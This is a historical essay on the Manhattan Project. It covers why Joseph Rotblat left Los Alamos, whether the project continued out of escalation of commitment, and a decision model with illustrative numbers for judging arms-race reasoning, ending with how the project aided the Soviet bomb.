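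Groves also looked for ways to act against Szilard. On 4 July he wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser and once Szilard's employer, as Gene Dannen recounts in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*. Dannen also found two later lists that sort the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the date they left the project. He infers that officials used the lists to punish the signatories, which is plausible but not proven.

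By July 1945 the scientists could only make requests, because they had lost most of their power by succeeding. They had been much harder to replace in 1943 and 1944, when the bomb still depended on their work, but few of them knew then that there was anything to object to. *Are you really in a race?* warns experts not to give up their power too easily.

### Escalation or a new reason?

The Manhattan Project may be an example of escalation of commitment, which means carrying on with a project because of what has been invested in it, after the reason for it has weakened. The German threat had faded, the government had spent well over a billion dollars, and officials were worried about how to account for it. But earlier spending can also make it sensible to continue, because less money is needed to finish. Someone with no stake in a project's past may well finish it if it is nearly complete.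 It is therefore hard to tell from the decision alone whether officials were protecting an investment or acting on a good new reason.

The leaders had written about Japan and about their own country's post-war position while they still feared Germany. This counts against the idea that they were simply rationalising to save the project, since one would then expect them to find new uses for the bomb only after the German threat had gone.

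The judgement of someone without a stake in the project would also help, and Truman came closest to being such a person. He had no part in starting it and had tried to investigate it as a senator. When he became president, he let it go ahead. But most of the money had been spent by then, and he heard about the project from Stimson and Groves, who had run it, and from Byrnes, who feared an investigation.

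The best evidence of escalation is that the leaders never reviewed the project in light of its new purpose. They had several months to ask whether a bomb for Japan was worth finishing, given the danger of an arms race, and Bush had remarked in June 1943 that the target made a difference. The new reason was probably sincere and, on the leaders' own terms, probably good enough to justify the remaining cost. Nobody had to defend it because of habit, past investment, and fear of Congress.

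A fairer test is whether the same men would have built the bomb for use against Japan alone in 1942, when almost all the money was still unspent. Rotblat told Makhijani that the scientists never worried about a Japanese bomb, and the warnings that prompted Washington to act between 1939 and 1942 were about Germany. Japan was probably reason enough to finish the project, but much less likely to have been reason enough to start it.

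## Who withdrew, and why were they so few?

Historians know of only one scientist who left Los Alamos because the original reason for building the bomb no longer applied. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, had joined to deter Hitler, and he resigned in late 1944 after hearing that Germany was not working on a bomb. A few other physicists, among them Lise Meitner, had refused to take part. Most of Rotblat's colleagues did not know what he had learned, and the security officers let him leave only on condition that he keep his reason secret.

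### A bomb to prevent the use of a bomb

Rotblat (1985) first told the story in public forty years later, in *Leaving the bomb project*. In 1989 he gave a longer version to Martin Sherwin, a historian of the bomb. The transcript is on the website of the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*.

Joseph Rotblat first thought of a bomb in Poland in February 1939, after his own experiments showed that fission releases neutrons. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, from 1998, he said he had tried to forget the idea because he believed scientists should not make weapons of mass destruction. But he expected Hitler to invade Poland, and he feared that German physicists would not share his scruples. That spring he moved to Liverpool to work with James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron.

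In August Rotblat went back to Poland to fetch his wife, Tola, and asked his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, what he should do. Rotblat told Sherwin that Wertenstein looked over his calculations and found nothing wrong with them. Wertenstein said that he would not work on such a weapon himself, but that Rotblat had to follow his own conscience. Tola was too ill to travel. According to the US Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat*, he left Warsaw without her two days before the German invasion and never saw her again.

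Poland's defeat within weeks convinced Rotblat that the Allies had to work on the bomb "in order that it should not be used". He reasoned that if Hitler might get one, the Allies could stop him using it only by having one too and threatening to retaliate. In November he took the idea to Chadwick, who gave him two assistants three days later. Frisch and Peierls made the same case for a counter-threat the following March, but Rotblat knew nothing of their work and believed that he had started the British effort himself. He told Sherwin that this made him feel more responsible than people whom others had recruited.

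Rotblat's purpose was narrower than that of the MAUD Committee, which wanted the bomb to help win the war. He wanted it only to deter a German bomb, so he had reason to stop once there was no German bomb to deter.

### Ten months at Los Alamos

Rotblat almost did not go to America. The agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill allowed only British subjects on the British team, and he refused to give up his Polish citizenship because he meant to go home after the war and help rebuild science there. Chadwick, who led the team, persuaded Groves to make an exception. Rotblat reached Los Alamos in early 1944, lodged with the Chadwicks and measured the gamma rays that nuclei give off when they split.

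What he saw there soon weakened his fear of Germany. The Americans needed an enormous amount of labour, money and industry, in a country that nobody was bombing, and they were still far from a bomb. Germany was unlikely to do the same during a war it was losing. Unlike Compton, he was reasoning from obstacles that any country would meet. Like Oppenheimer, he still worried that the Germans might have found a shortcut, so he kept working, though unhappily.

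In March 1944 Groves came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house and remarked, as Rotblat remembered it, that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Russians. Rotblat wrote in *Rotblat Account*, the museum's reprint of part of his essay, that he "felt deeply the sense of betrayal of an ally". Thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front, where they were holding down the German army while the Allies prepared to land in France. Rotblat was too stunned to answer, and Chadwick let the remark pass.

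Niels Bohr added to Rotblat's doubts. Bohr used to come to Rotblat's room in the morning to hear the BBC news, and sometimes stayed to talk about the arms race between East and West that he expected after the war. Rotblat told Sherwin that until then he had thought only about Germany.

Even so, Rotblat stayed for about seven more months. As long as a German bomb was possible, his reason for working on an Allied one still held, whatever Groves wanted it for. That autumn Chadwick, visiting from Washington, told him that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave.

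### The dossier and the cover story

Chadwick disagreed with Rotblat and expected trouble with the Americans, but accepted his request to leave. The decision was up to Captain Peer de Silva, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos, who showed Chadwick a thick file of allegations that Rotblat was a Soviet spy. According to the file, Rotblat had arranged with a contact in Santa Fe to return to England and then parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb.

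Rotblat had in fact been visiting someone in Santa Fe, whom the museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* identifies as Elspeth Bobbs. He told Sherwin that he had been trying to help a young woman in distress. Chadwick had given him permission, but the visits broke a security rule, which made him vulnerable. However, the agents had invented conversations, and Rotblat could show that the dates they gave were impossible. De Silva conceded that the file was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who exchanged e-mails with Rotblat, wrote in *The New York Review of Books* in 2005 that security officials had threatened to arrest Rotblat if he told anyone.

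The agreed cover story was that Joseph Rotblat was worried about his wife, Tola, in Poland, and his colleagues gave him a farewell party. On the way home he stayed with the Chadwicks in Washington, and Chadwick helped him put a box with all his research notes and letters on the train to New York. The box was missing when he arrived, and nobody ever found it. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944. The following March he learned that the Nazis had murdered Tola in the Belzec death camp. According to the Nuclear Museum, an accusation of spying kept him out of the United States until 1964.

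### Where the accounts differ

Rotblat told the story several times, and the details varied. One of the versions below is a television interview, GBH's *Interview with Joseph Rotblat, 1986*, which the Department of Energy quotes.

| Account | Groves's remark about the Russians | Chadwick's news about Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Rotblat's essay, 1985 | Subduing them was the "real purpose", though Rotblat does not vouch for the exact words | Towards the end of 1944 |
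| GBH interview, 1986, as the Department of Energy quotes it | Subduing them, "our main enemy", was the "whole purpose" | November 1944, the department's own date |
| Interview with Sherwin, 1989 | Subduing them was one purpose | October 1944 |
| Bernstein in The New York Review of Books, 2005 | The real reason was to keep them in check | After the Alsos team reached Strasbourg |

The wording matters because "the whole purpose" would imply that the fear of Germany was a pretext. "One purpose" fits the other evidence better, since Groves still refused to rule out a German bomb in his January 1944 letter to Dill, but he may well have exaggerated at dinner. Rotblat's memory is the only evidence for any version. In a comment on Wellerstein (2012), *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Groves's biographer Stan Norris notes that Groves was at Los Alamos on 1–3 March and 25–29 March 1944, so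 a dinner on one of those visits is possible. Wellerstein finds the remark plausible, though a little "too perfect".

Sherwin was surprised when Rotblat said October, because the Alsos team had not reached Strasbourg by then. Rotblat told him he was sure. He was probably right that the news came before Strasbourg, because British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that Germany had no serious programme, and Chadwick saw some of the most secret reports. Chadwick had once asked Rotblat to work out whether the odd structures the Germans were building on the Channel coast could be for firing radioactive material at London. Rotblat calculated that Germany could not make enough of it.

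Bernstein only presumed that the news came from Groves. Norris thinks the Alsos findings convinced Groves at the end of November or the start of December, an earlier date than Wellerstein gives, but adds that Groves tried to limit what the scientists heard so that they would keep working. The Alsos team entered Strasbourg on 25 November and Rotblat sailed on 24 December, which would have left only four weeks for the news to reach Chadwick and then Rotblat, and for Rotblat to resign, answer the spying charges and cross the country. But Rotblat was not always reliable about months. He told Sherwin that he had arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944, though Groves's appointment book puts him in Washington on 25 February. If he made a similar mistake about Chadwick's news, it could have come in November, the Department of Energy's date, rather than October.

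If this is right, Rotblat acted on a British judgement that Groves had known about for most of a year and had found inconclusive. Rotblat could act on less proof because the project would go on without him, whereas if Groves had stopped the whole project and been wrong, Germany might have had a monopoly on the bomb.

### Personal motives

In his essay, Rotblat warned that he had left out "extraneous personal elements" but that they were not unimportant. His biographer Andrew Brown has tried to supply them from Rotblat's papers, which were newly available, according to Times Higher Education's *Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience* (2012). Wellerstein reports that Brown argues Rotblat was partly pushed out. Rotblat had family in Poland and still refused British citizenship, and Groves did not want people taking knowledge of the bomb to other countries after the war. French scientists on the Canadian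 side of the project were also asking to go back to Paris and see Joliot, who was a known Communist by then. This caused a row between Washington and London, and Chadwick could make his position easier by removing anyone who was not British.

The dates suggest that the French dispute did not cause Rotblat to leave. Wellerstein notes that the dispute surfaced in December 1944, and by Rotblat's account he had asked to leave by then. The dispute could explain why nobody tried very hard to keep him. But Rotblat's account is not entirely reliable, since *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013), an article in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, finds that some of his papers contradict it.

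Rotblat's worry about his wife, Tola, was real, which made it a good cover story, and it is impossible to say how much it influenced his decision to leave. He had been worried about her since 1939, so worry alone does not explain why he left when he did, but Soviet troops had entered Poland in 1944, which gave him some hope of finding her. The news about Germany is still the best explanation of the timing, because it removed the only reason he had given for working on the bomb.

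Brown also points out that for some years after the war Rotblat knowingly taught nuclear physics to people who would go on to work in the British atomic programme. So in 1944 he left one project that had lost its purpose, and his wider break with nuclear weapons came later. The introduction to Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, still says he left "on moral grounds".

### Was he the only one?

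The Department of Energy says Rotblat was the only scientist at wartime Los Alamos to leave for moral reasons. The physicist John Holdren's obituary of Rotblat, *Retrospective*, is more careful, calling him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. GBH calls him the only scientist who ever quit the Manhattan Project, which cannot be literally true, since scientists came and went throughout the war.

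Nobody has named a second person who fits Holdren's description, but the evidence that there was none is weak. Rotblat's case stayed out of the public record for forty years. He told Sherwin that he had not wanted to talk about it and had written the essay only because Holdren, a board member of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pressed him to. Someone who had the same thought in 1945 and quietly took a university job would have left no record of it.

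Other physicists refused to join at all. *Shadow of the Bomb*, Marnham's review of Brown's biography, names Max Born and Lise Meitner. The British are said to have invited Meitner in 1943, and she is widely quoted as replying that she would have nothing to do with a bomb. Franco Rasetti, who had been Fermi's close collaborator in Rome, turned down an offer from the British and Canadian group in Montreal. He later explained that he could see no good coming from new and more terrible weapons. Born's reasons for staying out are harder to establish. He signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto against nuclear weapons in 1955, but that is better evidence of his views after Hiroshima than of his reasons during the war.

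Isidor Rabi, who had urged Fermi in 1939 to take the danger seriously, turned down Oppenheimer's request to be his deputy at Los Alamos. By most accounts he did not want three centuries of physics to culminate in a weapon of mass destruction, and he thought his work on radar would do more to win the war. Oppenheimer answered that the Nazis did not leave them the choice. Rabi stayed with radar but visited Los Alamos as a consultant.

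Meitner, Rasetti and Rabi made their decisions while nearly everyone still feared a German bomb. Meitner and Rasetti objected to the weapon itself, so no report from Germany would have changed their answer. Their refusals raise the question of whether a scientist should make such weapons for any reason. Rotblat had accepted the race argument and worked on the bomb for five years because of it, so his departure shows what follows from taking that argument literally.

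### Why his colleagues stayed

Rotblat asked himself why others who had joined because of Germany did not also leave. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. These scientists thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some put off the debate even longer because they believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed with him that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers.

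He thought that all these people were a minority, and that most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. This is the least reliable part of his explanation, because he could not discuss the question with anyone at Los Alamos after he resigned, and he was not there in the last months, when Robert Wilson and others were arguing about what the bomb would do to civilisation. In 1998 he was gentler, saying that war made people throw their moral values overboard and that news of Japan's cruelty to prisoners had changed many scientists' minds about using the bomb.

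Richard Feynman, then a young theorist at Los Alamos, gave a reason for staying that is not on Rotblat's list. Shortly before his death, he told the BBC that in the race against time he had forgotten to think about why he joined, according to *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002).

Rotblat also had advantages that he did not dwell on. Chadwick passed him intelligence that few other scientists at Los Alamos heard, and because Rotblat belonged to the British team, he answered to Chadwick and did not need Oppenheimer's permission. Until May 1945, most of those who had joined only because of Germany did not know that this reason no longer applied. After the German surrender they all knew, but the test was ten weeks away and the argument had shifted to Japan. So only a few people could have made Rotblat's choice when he did, which probably explains his isolation better than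 a general lack of conscience does.

### What one departure could achieve

Rotblat's departure made almost no difference to the project. He was a gifted experimenter, but he was measuring gamma rays, and by his own account the hard problem was implosion, the use of shaped explosives to squeeze plutonium evenly, which was not his field. A withdrawal would have mattered only if it delayed the bomb by months. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, a government study of the effects of Allied bombing, judged in 1946 that Japan would probably have surrendered before 1 November 1945 even without the atomic bombs. If that is right, which historians dispute, the first bomb would have had to be about twelve weeks late for the war to end without it. One man could not have caused such a delay by leaving, but several of the people working on implosion might have if they had left together.

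A departure can also influence colleagues. If Rotblat had explained his, they would have learned that a man who had joined to deter Hitler now believed, strongly enough to give up his post, that there was nothing to deter. Suppose a hundred scientists had joined only because of Germany. One leaves unprompted, five would leave if they saw one person go, and ten more would leave if they saw at least five go. If the first explains himself, sixteen leave. If he says he misses his wife, the others have no reason to follow, and he is the only one to leave. These numbers are invented, and without the five who need only one example, an open departure would also have led no one else to leave.

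There is some evidence for each possibility. Wilson wrote that leaving had never occurred to him, so a colleague's example might at least have made him consider it. But the news of Germany's defeat in May 1945 was not enough on its own, since everyone heard it and historians know of nobody at Los Alamos who left because of it.

The army had a good reason to keep Rotblat from speaking in public, since that would have revealed the project to Germany and Japan. That reason did not apply to his colleagues, who already knew they were building a bomb. The only secret he could have told them was that Germany was not building one. At Chicago, Byers writes, the army ordered the younger scientists to meet only in groups of two or three, but they held their seminars anyway.

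Secrecy may also have weakened the effect of Rotblat's departure on the people in charge. On 27 March 1945, three months after Rotblat sailed, Patterson asked Groves whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. Groves said he had heard no rumours of it, and that backing out would badly damage the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. According to Groves's note, which Byers quotes, the two men agreed that Germany's defeat "would remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead. Groves may not have known why Rotblat had left, or he may have discounted him because he had objected to working on the bomb rather than to using it.

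Finally, someone who leaves can set an example for people in later projects, as Rotblat eventually did. He helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the conferences. But his example came too late for physicists deciding around 1950 whether to work on the hydrogen bomb, who could not have read his reasons for leaving. People who resign from AI companies today can publish their reasons immediately.

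After Hiroshima, Rotblat proposed a moratorium on research related to nuclear weapons. According to Martin Underwood's biography, *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), he had come to think that his reasoning of 1939 was wrong, because Hitler would have used the bomb whatever the consequences. Even so, Rotblat wrote in 1985 that he could not guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation. His colleagues in Liverpool seem to have liked the idea of a moratorium. The harshest opposition came from two left-wing physicists, Patrick Blackett and Cecil Powell, who objected that a halt would leave the United States with a monopoly, and free to dictate terms, until the Soviet Union had a bomb.

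## Was it reasonable to start the project on what was known?

It was reasonable to begin research in 1939 and to spend more as the bomb began to look feasible, because a German bomb was possible and would have been terrible. The decision to build the factories is harder to defend, because Roosevelt approved them before anyone had seriously tried to find out whether Germany was building its own. Whether the project was reasonable also depends on how much harm one expected from the bomb itself.

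### Judging a decision by what people knew

The Allies were wrong about Germany, but their decision to start the project could still have been reasonable, because a good decision can rest on a belief that turns out to be false. LSE's *Daniel Ellsberg* (2023) explains expected utility theory, the standard theory of such choices, with an urn that holds 70 red balls and 30 black ones. Under the theory, a person multiplies how good each possible outcome would be by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. Betting on red at even money is therefore a good decision, even if the ball turns out to be black.

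We should judge the people who started the Manhattan Project in the same way, by the evidence they had. But they were also responsible for evidence they could easily have obtained and did not look for, just as someone who could have looked into the urn before betting has less of an excuse.

### A model with invented numbers

A small model helps show what the decision depended on. Its numbers are invented and measure how bad an outcome is, whether in money, lives or freedom. Let r be the chance that the rival is racing. If it is, the expected loss is 50 without a competing project and 20 with one, allowing for the chance that the rival fails. If the rival is not racing, it does no damage. The project itself adds 5 to the loss in either case.

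Without the project, the expected loss is 50r. With it, the expected loss is 20r + 5. The project therefore lowers the expected loss when 30r is greater than 5, which means r is above 1/6, or about 17 per cent. The last column of the table gives the value of information, which is how much learning the truth before deciding would lower the expected loss.

| Chance that the rival is racing | Expected loss without the project | Expected loss with the project | Better choice | Value of knowing first |
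|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 5.4 | Do not build | 0.5 |
| 17% (1/6) | 8.3 | 8.3 | Either | 4.2 |
| 30% | 15 | 11 | Build | 3.5 |
| 90% | 45 | 23 | Build | 0.5 |

If there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival is racing, it is right to build, even though the project will turn out to have been unnecessary in seven cases out of ten. That outcome is not evidence of a bad decision. The race argument can therefore be sound when it moves from "a rival may be racing" to "build now".

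Nobody could calculate the chance of a German bomb, but a leader only needed to judge whether it was above the threshold. The threshold for spending money was probably much lower than 1/6. If one weighs the project's whole cost against the cost of the war, as Groves did in his letter to Dill, the threshold is less than one per cent. In 1941 and 1942, almost anyone who knew the physics would have put the chance of a German bomb higher than that.

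### What it was worth to know

Suppose that r is 0.3 and that one can learn whether the rival is racing before deciding. One then builds only if it is, for an expected loss of 0.3 × 25, or 7.5. Building without knowing gives an expected loss of 11, so the knowledge is worth 3.5, or 70 per cent of the project's cost. It is worth most near the threshold, where one is least sure whether to build, and very little when one is already almost certain whether the rival is racing.

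Real intelligence is imperfect. Suppose a search never raises a false alarm but misses a racing rival one time in four. If it finds nothing, the chance that the rival is racing falls from 30 per cent to about 10, which is below the threshold for building. Such a search lowers the expected loss by about 1.6, to about 9.4, so it is worth about a third of the cost of the whole project.

Waiting for the answer may also make the project less effective. Frisch and Peierls had argued in 1940 that it would be too late to start once Germany was known to have a bomb. If a late start halved the protection that the project gives, the loss against a racing rival would be 35 instead of 20. Waiting for the truth would then give an expected loss of 12, slightly worse than building at once. This is a good reason not to wait for intelligence before starting, though intelligence can still be gathered while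 the work goes on.

### Why money already spent does not count

Now suppose that new evidence lowers r to 0.02 when 4 of the project's 5 units have already been used. The total loss is 4 + 1 = 5 if the project stops and 4 + 1 + 0.4 = 5.4 if it finishes. The 4 appears in both totals, so its size doesn't affect which is smaller.

Whether finishing is worthwhile depends on the money still to be spent. With one unit left to pay, it is worthwhile only if r is above 1/30, or about 3 per cent. With half a unit left, the threshold is about 1.7 per cent, so it would be right to finish even at r = 0.02.

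### When the project is itself a danger

So far the model has included the project's cost but no risk of harm from the project itself. If the project also has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone, with a loss of 100, the expected loss from building rises by 5. The value of r above which building is better then rises from 1/6 to 1/3. At r = 0.3 it is now better not to build, because the expected loss is 15 without the project and 16 with it. Learning the truth before deciding would reduce the expected loss by 6, which is more than the project's cost.

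This kind of danger also changes the argument about finishing. If the disaster can happen only when the weapon is complete, progress on the project does not reduce the danger. Even if the remaining work cost nothing, finishing would be worthwhile only if r were above 1/6. It can therefore be right to abandon an almost finished project, even if doing so would save very little.

### The fear of setting fire to the air

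The scientists faced a danger like this early on. According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023), the physicist Edward Teller suggested in 1942 that the heat of a fission bomb might ignite the atmosphere. At very high temperatures, light nuclei collide hard enough to fuse into heavier ones, which releases energy. If a bomb fused some of the nitrogen that makes up most of the air, and this released enough heat to fuse the nitrogen around it, the reaction could spread around the world.

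Oppenheimer took the worry seriously enough to travel to the Michigan lake where Compton was on holiday. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) and Becker Medical Library's *Oppenheimer* both date the visit to July 1943. The summer of 1942 seems more likely, since Oppenheimer would hardly have waited a year to report such a fear. Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending the human race. According to her 1959 article, he held that the work should go on only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and the calculations had put it just under that.

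Other evidence suggests that no such calculation existed. Bethe, who thought the idea wrong from the start, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures. The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the scientists' technical report that would give a probability. When he asked Bethe through a colleague in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Nautilus doubts how much of Buck's interview took place, because many of the quotations match Compton's own 1956 book almost word for word. This is a stronger reason to distrust the interview than to doubt that Compton held the views. Kent points out that, as far as he knows, Compton never corrected the article, although it made him look as if he had gambled with everyone's life.

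In the technical report, LA-602, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose. Hot electrons give off radiation, which carries heat away because air is transparent to it. Where they did not know a quantity, they chose the most dangerous value, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react about as readily as their size allows. They found that the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but only a bomb far larger than any then planned could produce those, and in that case a further effect would drain more energy from the electrons. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but wrote that the argument was complex and its experimental basis unsatisfactory, and asked for more work.

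This report is dated August 1946, a year after Hiroshima, so it cannot have reassured anyone in 1945. Popular accounts often wrongly place it before the Trinity test. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an unpublished report in 1943, and the physicists had satisfied themselves before the test that ignition was impossible. By then ignition was a subject for jokes, and according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Fermi took bets on it. But the flash at Trinity lasted much longer than Conant had expected, and he briefly thought that the atmosphere had ignited. In October 1945 Teller told Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the scientists' conclusions then depended on longer extrapolations from known facts.

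Compton's limit, if he really set one, was extremely strict. In the model, building at r = 0.3 saves 4 when the project is harmless. A three-in-a-million chance of disaster would cancel that saving only if the disaster were a loss of about 1.3 million, some 27,000 times as bad as facing a racing rival without a bomb. Kent thinks expected deaths are a good measure of such risks. With about 2.3 billion people alive in the early 1940s, three in a million is roughly 7,000 expected deaths, which is small compared with the war's death toll. But that count leaves out everyone who would never be born, and including them would justify a much stricter limit.

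Compton overlooked that if a fission bomb could ignite the air, a German bomb could do it too, and Allied restraint would not prevent that. Accepting Nazi rule to save mankind makes sense only if the Nazis would also hold back or would fail to build a bomb. Suppose in the model that the danger comes from the laws of physics, so that a racing rival's bomb would carry the same 5 per cent risk. One's own project then adds to the danger only if the rival is not racing, and the threshold falls from 1/3 to 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

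Hitler may have heard of a similar fear. Speer wrote in his memoirs, published in 1970, that he had asked Heisenberg whether scientists could keep a chain reaction under control with absolute certainty, and did not get a clear answer. Speer added that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought that the earth under his rule might turn into "a glowing star". *Are you really in a race?* counts Heisenberg's uncertainty among three reasons why Germany did not try to build a bomb. Nautilus rejects that reason and says the German scientists doubted they could finish in time, which fits the decisions of 1942 much better. Speer's question also seems to have been about runaway fission rather than the fusion that worried Teller.

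The physicists dealt with the fear of igniting the atmosphere better than the project dealt with the fear of Germany. They identified the danger and asked people to calculate it, and at least one leader seems to have had a limit in mind beyond which he would stop. Groves set no such limit for the German threat. But the physicists had an easier problem, because a few theorists could work on it in private without spies.

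### Could the bomb have deterred Hitler?

The model assumes that one's own project reduces the loss from 50 to 20. For Rotblat, all of that reduction depended on the threat of retaliation, and he later doubted that the threat would have worked. He wrote that if Hitler had had a bomb, his last order from the bunker in Berlin would very likely have been to destroy London, even if Germany suffered terribly in return. Rotblat thought Hitler would have seen this as a heroic way to go down.

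If Rotblat was right, the project offered much less protection. Suppose it reduced the loss only from 50 to 40. Building would then be worthwhile only if r were above 1/2, and never if the 5 per cent risk of disaster also applied. So the case for building a bomb purely as a deterrent depends heavily on the enemy's character, and a regime frightening enough to make people want a deterrent may also be one that a deterrent cannot restrain.

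Rotblat's doubt is strongest for the last days of a lost war, when Hitler had nothing left to protect. In 1942 or 1943 he still had a country to lose, and he would have needed other people to carry out an order to use the bomb. Germany had nerve gas and did not use it on the battlefield, perhaps partly because its leaders feared retaliation in kind. An Allied bomb might also have helped in other ways, such as by ending the war before a German one was ready.

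### Cheaper ways to guard against a German bomb

The Allies had options between a full project and nothing. The table compares several plans in the model when r is 0.3 and the project itself is harmless.

| Plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 15 |
| Build the whole project at once | 11 |
| Learn the truth first, if waiting costs nothing | 7.5 |
| Learn the truth first, if waiting halves the protection | 12 |
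| Spend 1 now to keep to the timetable, learn the truth, then spend the other 4 only if the rival is racing | 8.2 |
| Spend 1 on sabotage that halves the loss from a racing rival | 8.5 |

The staged plan does well because it gains time. If waiting halves the protection, the staged plan is better than waiting whenever r is above 1/16, or about 6 per cent. Someone who thinks a full project is unjustified can therefore still have good reason to fund its first stage.

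The Americans did begin in stages, though more from doubt about the bomb than by design. After Roosevelt's committee spent $6,000 in early 1940, the National Defense Research Committee, which organised military research, signed a contract that November with Columbia University for work on uranium fission, according to the Cosmos Club (2023). By the following spring the government wanted someone to decide which theories might lead to a usable weapon, and it chose Compton. Reviewers then did a good job of examining whether a bomb would work, how much it would cost and how long it would take, but nobody carried out a comparable review of the German effort before Roosevelt approved the plants.

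Better intelligence was the most obvious thing missing. In March 1940 Frisch and Peierls listed signs of German work on a bomb, but the Americans did not set up a group to look for them until more than three years later. Some of the delay may have been prudent, since asking about uranium could have revealed the Allies' interest to the Germans. But the Allies could have looked for mines, power plants and missing physicists without mentioning a bomb, as the Alsos mission later showed.

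Sabotage was cheap, and the Norwegian heavy-water plant was the German project's weakest point. But even if the raids had stopped the supply of heavy water completely, they would not have affected a plant that separated uranium-235 or a reactor that used graphite, and in 1942 the Allies did not know that Germany had neither. Sabotage also depended on intelligence, because it could replace a bomb project only if the Allies knew which route the Germans were taking.

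With these measures, it would still have been reasonable to start the project, but also to commit to the factories later or give them up sooner. The measures cost little compared with Oak Ridge.

### Was it a mistake?

*Are you really in a race?*, by Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, is a warning that draws on the Manhattan Project and the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Belfield grants that, given what they knew at the time, the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante" to work on a deterrent. He still calls the project a mistake, because it rested on a false belief and brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. He notes that Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all concluded that a bomb would cost too much and would probably come too late for the war,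 and he thinks the United States could have decided the same.

Christian Ruhl, who was finishing a report on military uses of AI, replied that Belfield's account showed some hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was more predictable than it was. He pointed out that if the scientists' worst fears had been correct, a murderous regime might have got the bomb first and dominated its region permanently or become a global superpower. He thought the leaders had been right to go ahead, given what they did not know. Belfield agreed about 1939 to 1942, but said that accurate information would have been useful in 1942 or 1943, and that when it came, it did not stop the work.

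They therefore disagreed little about the decision to start. In July 2022 they published a joint article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*. In it they call for vigilance towards real rivals but warn against what the political scientist Charles Glaser calls suboptimal arming, a build-up "poorly matched to its security environment".

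Belfield's practical advice is harder to reconcile with his concession. He says people should be "highly confident" that a rival has a crash programme before advocating one. In the model, that is far too strict for a harmless project, which is worth starting at a 17 per cent chance that a rival has one. For the threshold to reach 90 per cent, the project would need a 22 per cent chance of the disaster scored as a loss of 100. His rule therefore suits a technology that is very dangerous to its own builders. It would have been wrong for the bomb unless one counted the arms race and the later risk of nuclear war among its harms, as Belfield does but hardly anyone on the project did in 1942.

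His comparison with the other powers is also weaker than it looks, because the United States could wait three years for a weapon and Germany could not. But if a bomb would probably come too late for four countries, that was a reason to doubt that Germany would have one in time.

Belfield also mentions cases where countries underestimated their rivals, such as the American belief that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build a bomb. When a reader objected that these cases had no effect on his conclusions, Belfield agreed that he had not tried to show that countries usually overestimate their rivals, and said he had wanted to give people an example to remember.

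Pablo Stafforini, another reader of the post, thought that the more serious failure came later. Once people have invested heavily in a project, he wrote, they are much less likely to abandon it, even after enough evidence arrives that there is no race. As support, he said that Rotblat had acted on information that every scientist at Los Alamos had. That is true of only one of the two reasons Rotblat gave in his essay, the growing evidence that the war in Europe would end before the bomb was ready. Anyone at Los Alamos who followed the BBC news and knew how the work was going could have seen that. Rotblat's other reason was Chadwick's news that the Germans had given up their project, which few others heard.

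## Did building the bomb first bring the safety it promised?

Germany never built an atomic bomb, so the Allied bomb protected nobody from a German one. The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949, but its leaders found little they could do with that monopoly. They failed to exchange it for a system of international control, and they decided against using it to force one on the Soviet Union. The Allied project had also helped Soviet scientists build their own bomb. Officials in Washington later applied the argument for racing Germany to the Soviet Union, first over the hydrogen bomb and then over missiles.

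### How the project helped its next rival

Stalin decided in 1945 to push for an atomic bomb. Einstein and Compton had to guess whether a hostile power might build one first, but after Hiroshima Stalin knew that a hostile power had done so.

The Allied project also saved Soviet scientists time. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, passed what he knew to Moscow. The Nuclear Museum says he attended a conference on the hydrogen bomb after the war with Teller and the mathematician John von Neumann. The first Soviet bomb exploded on 29 August 1949 with the force of about 22,000 tons of TNT. It may have been very similar to the Nagasaki bomb, according to the Lyncean Group, a science society.

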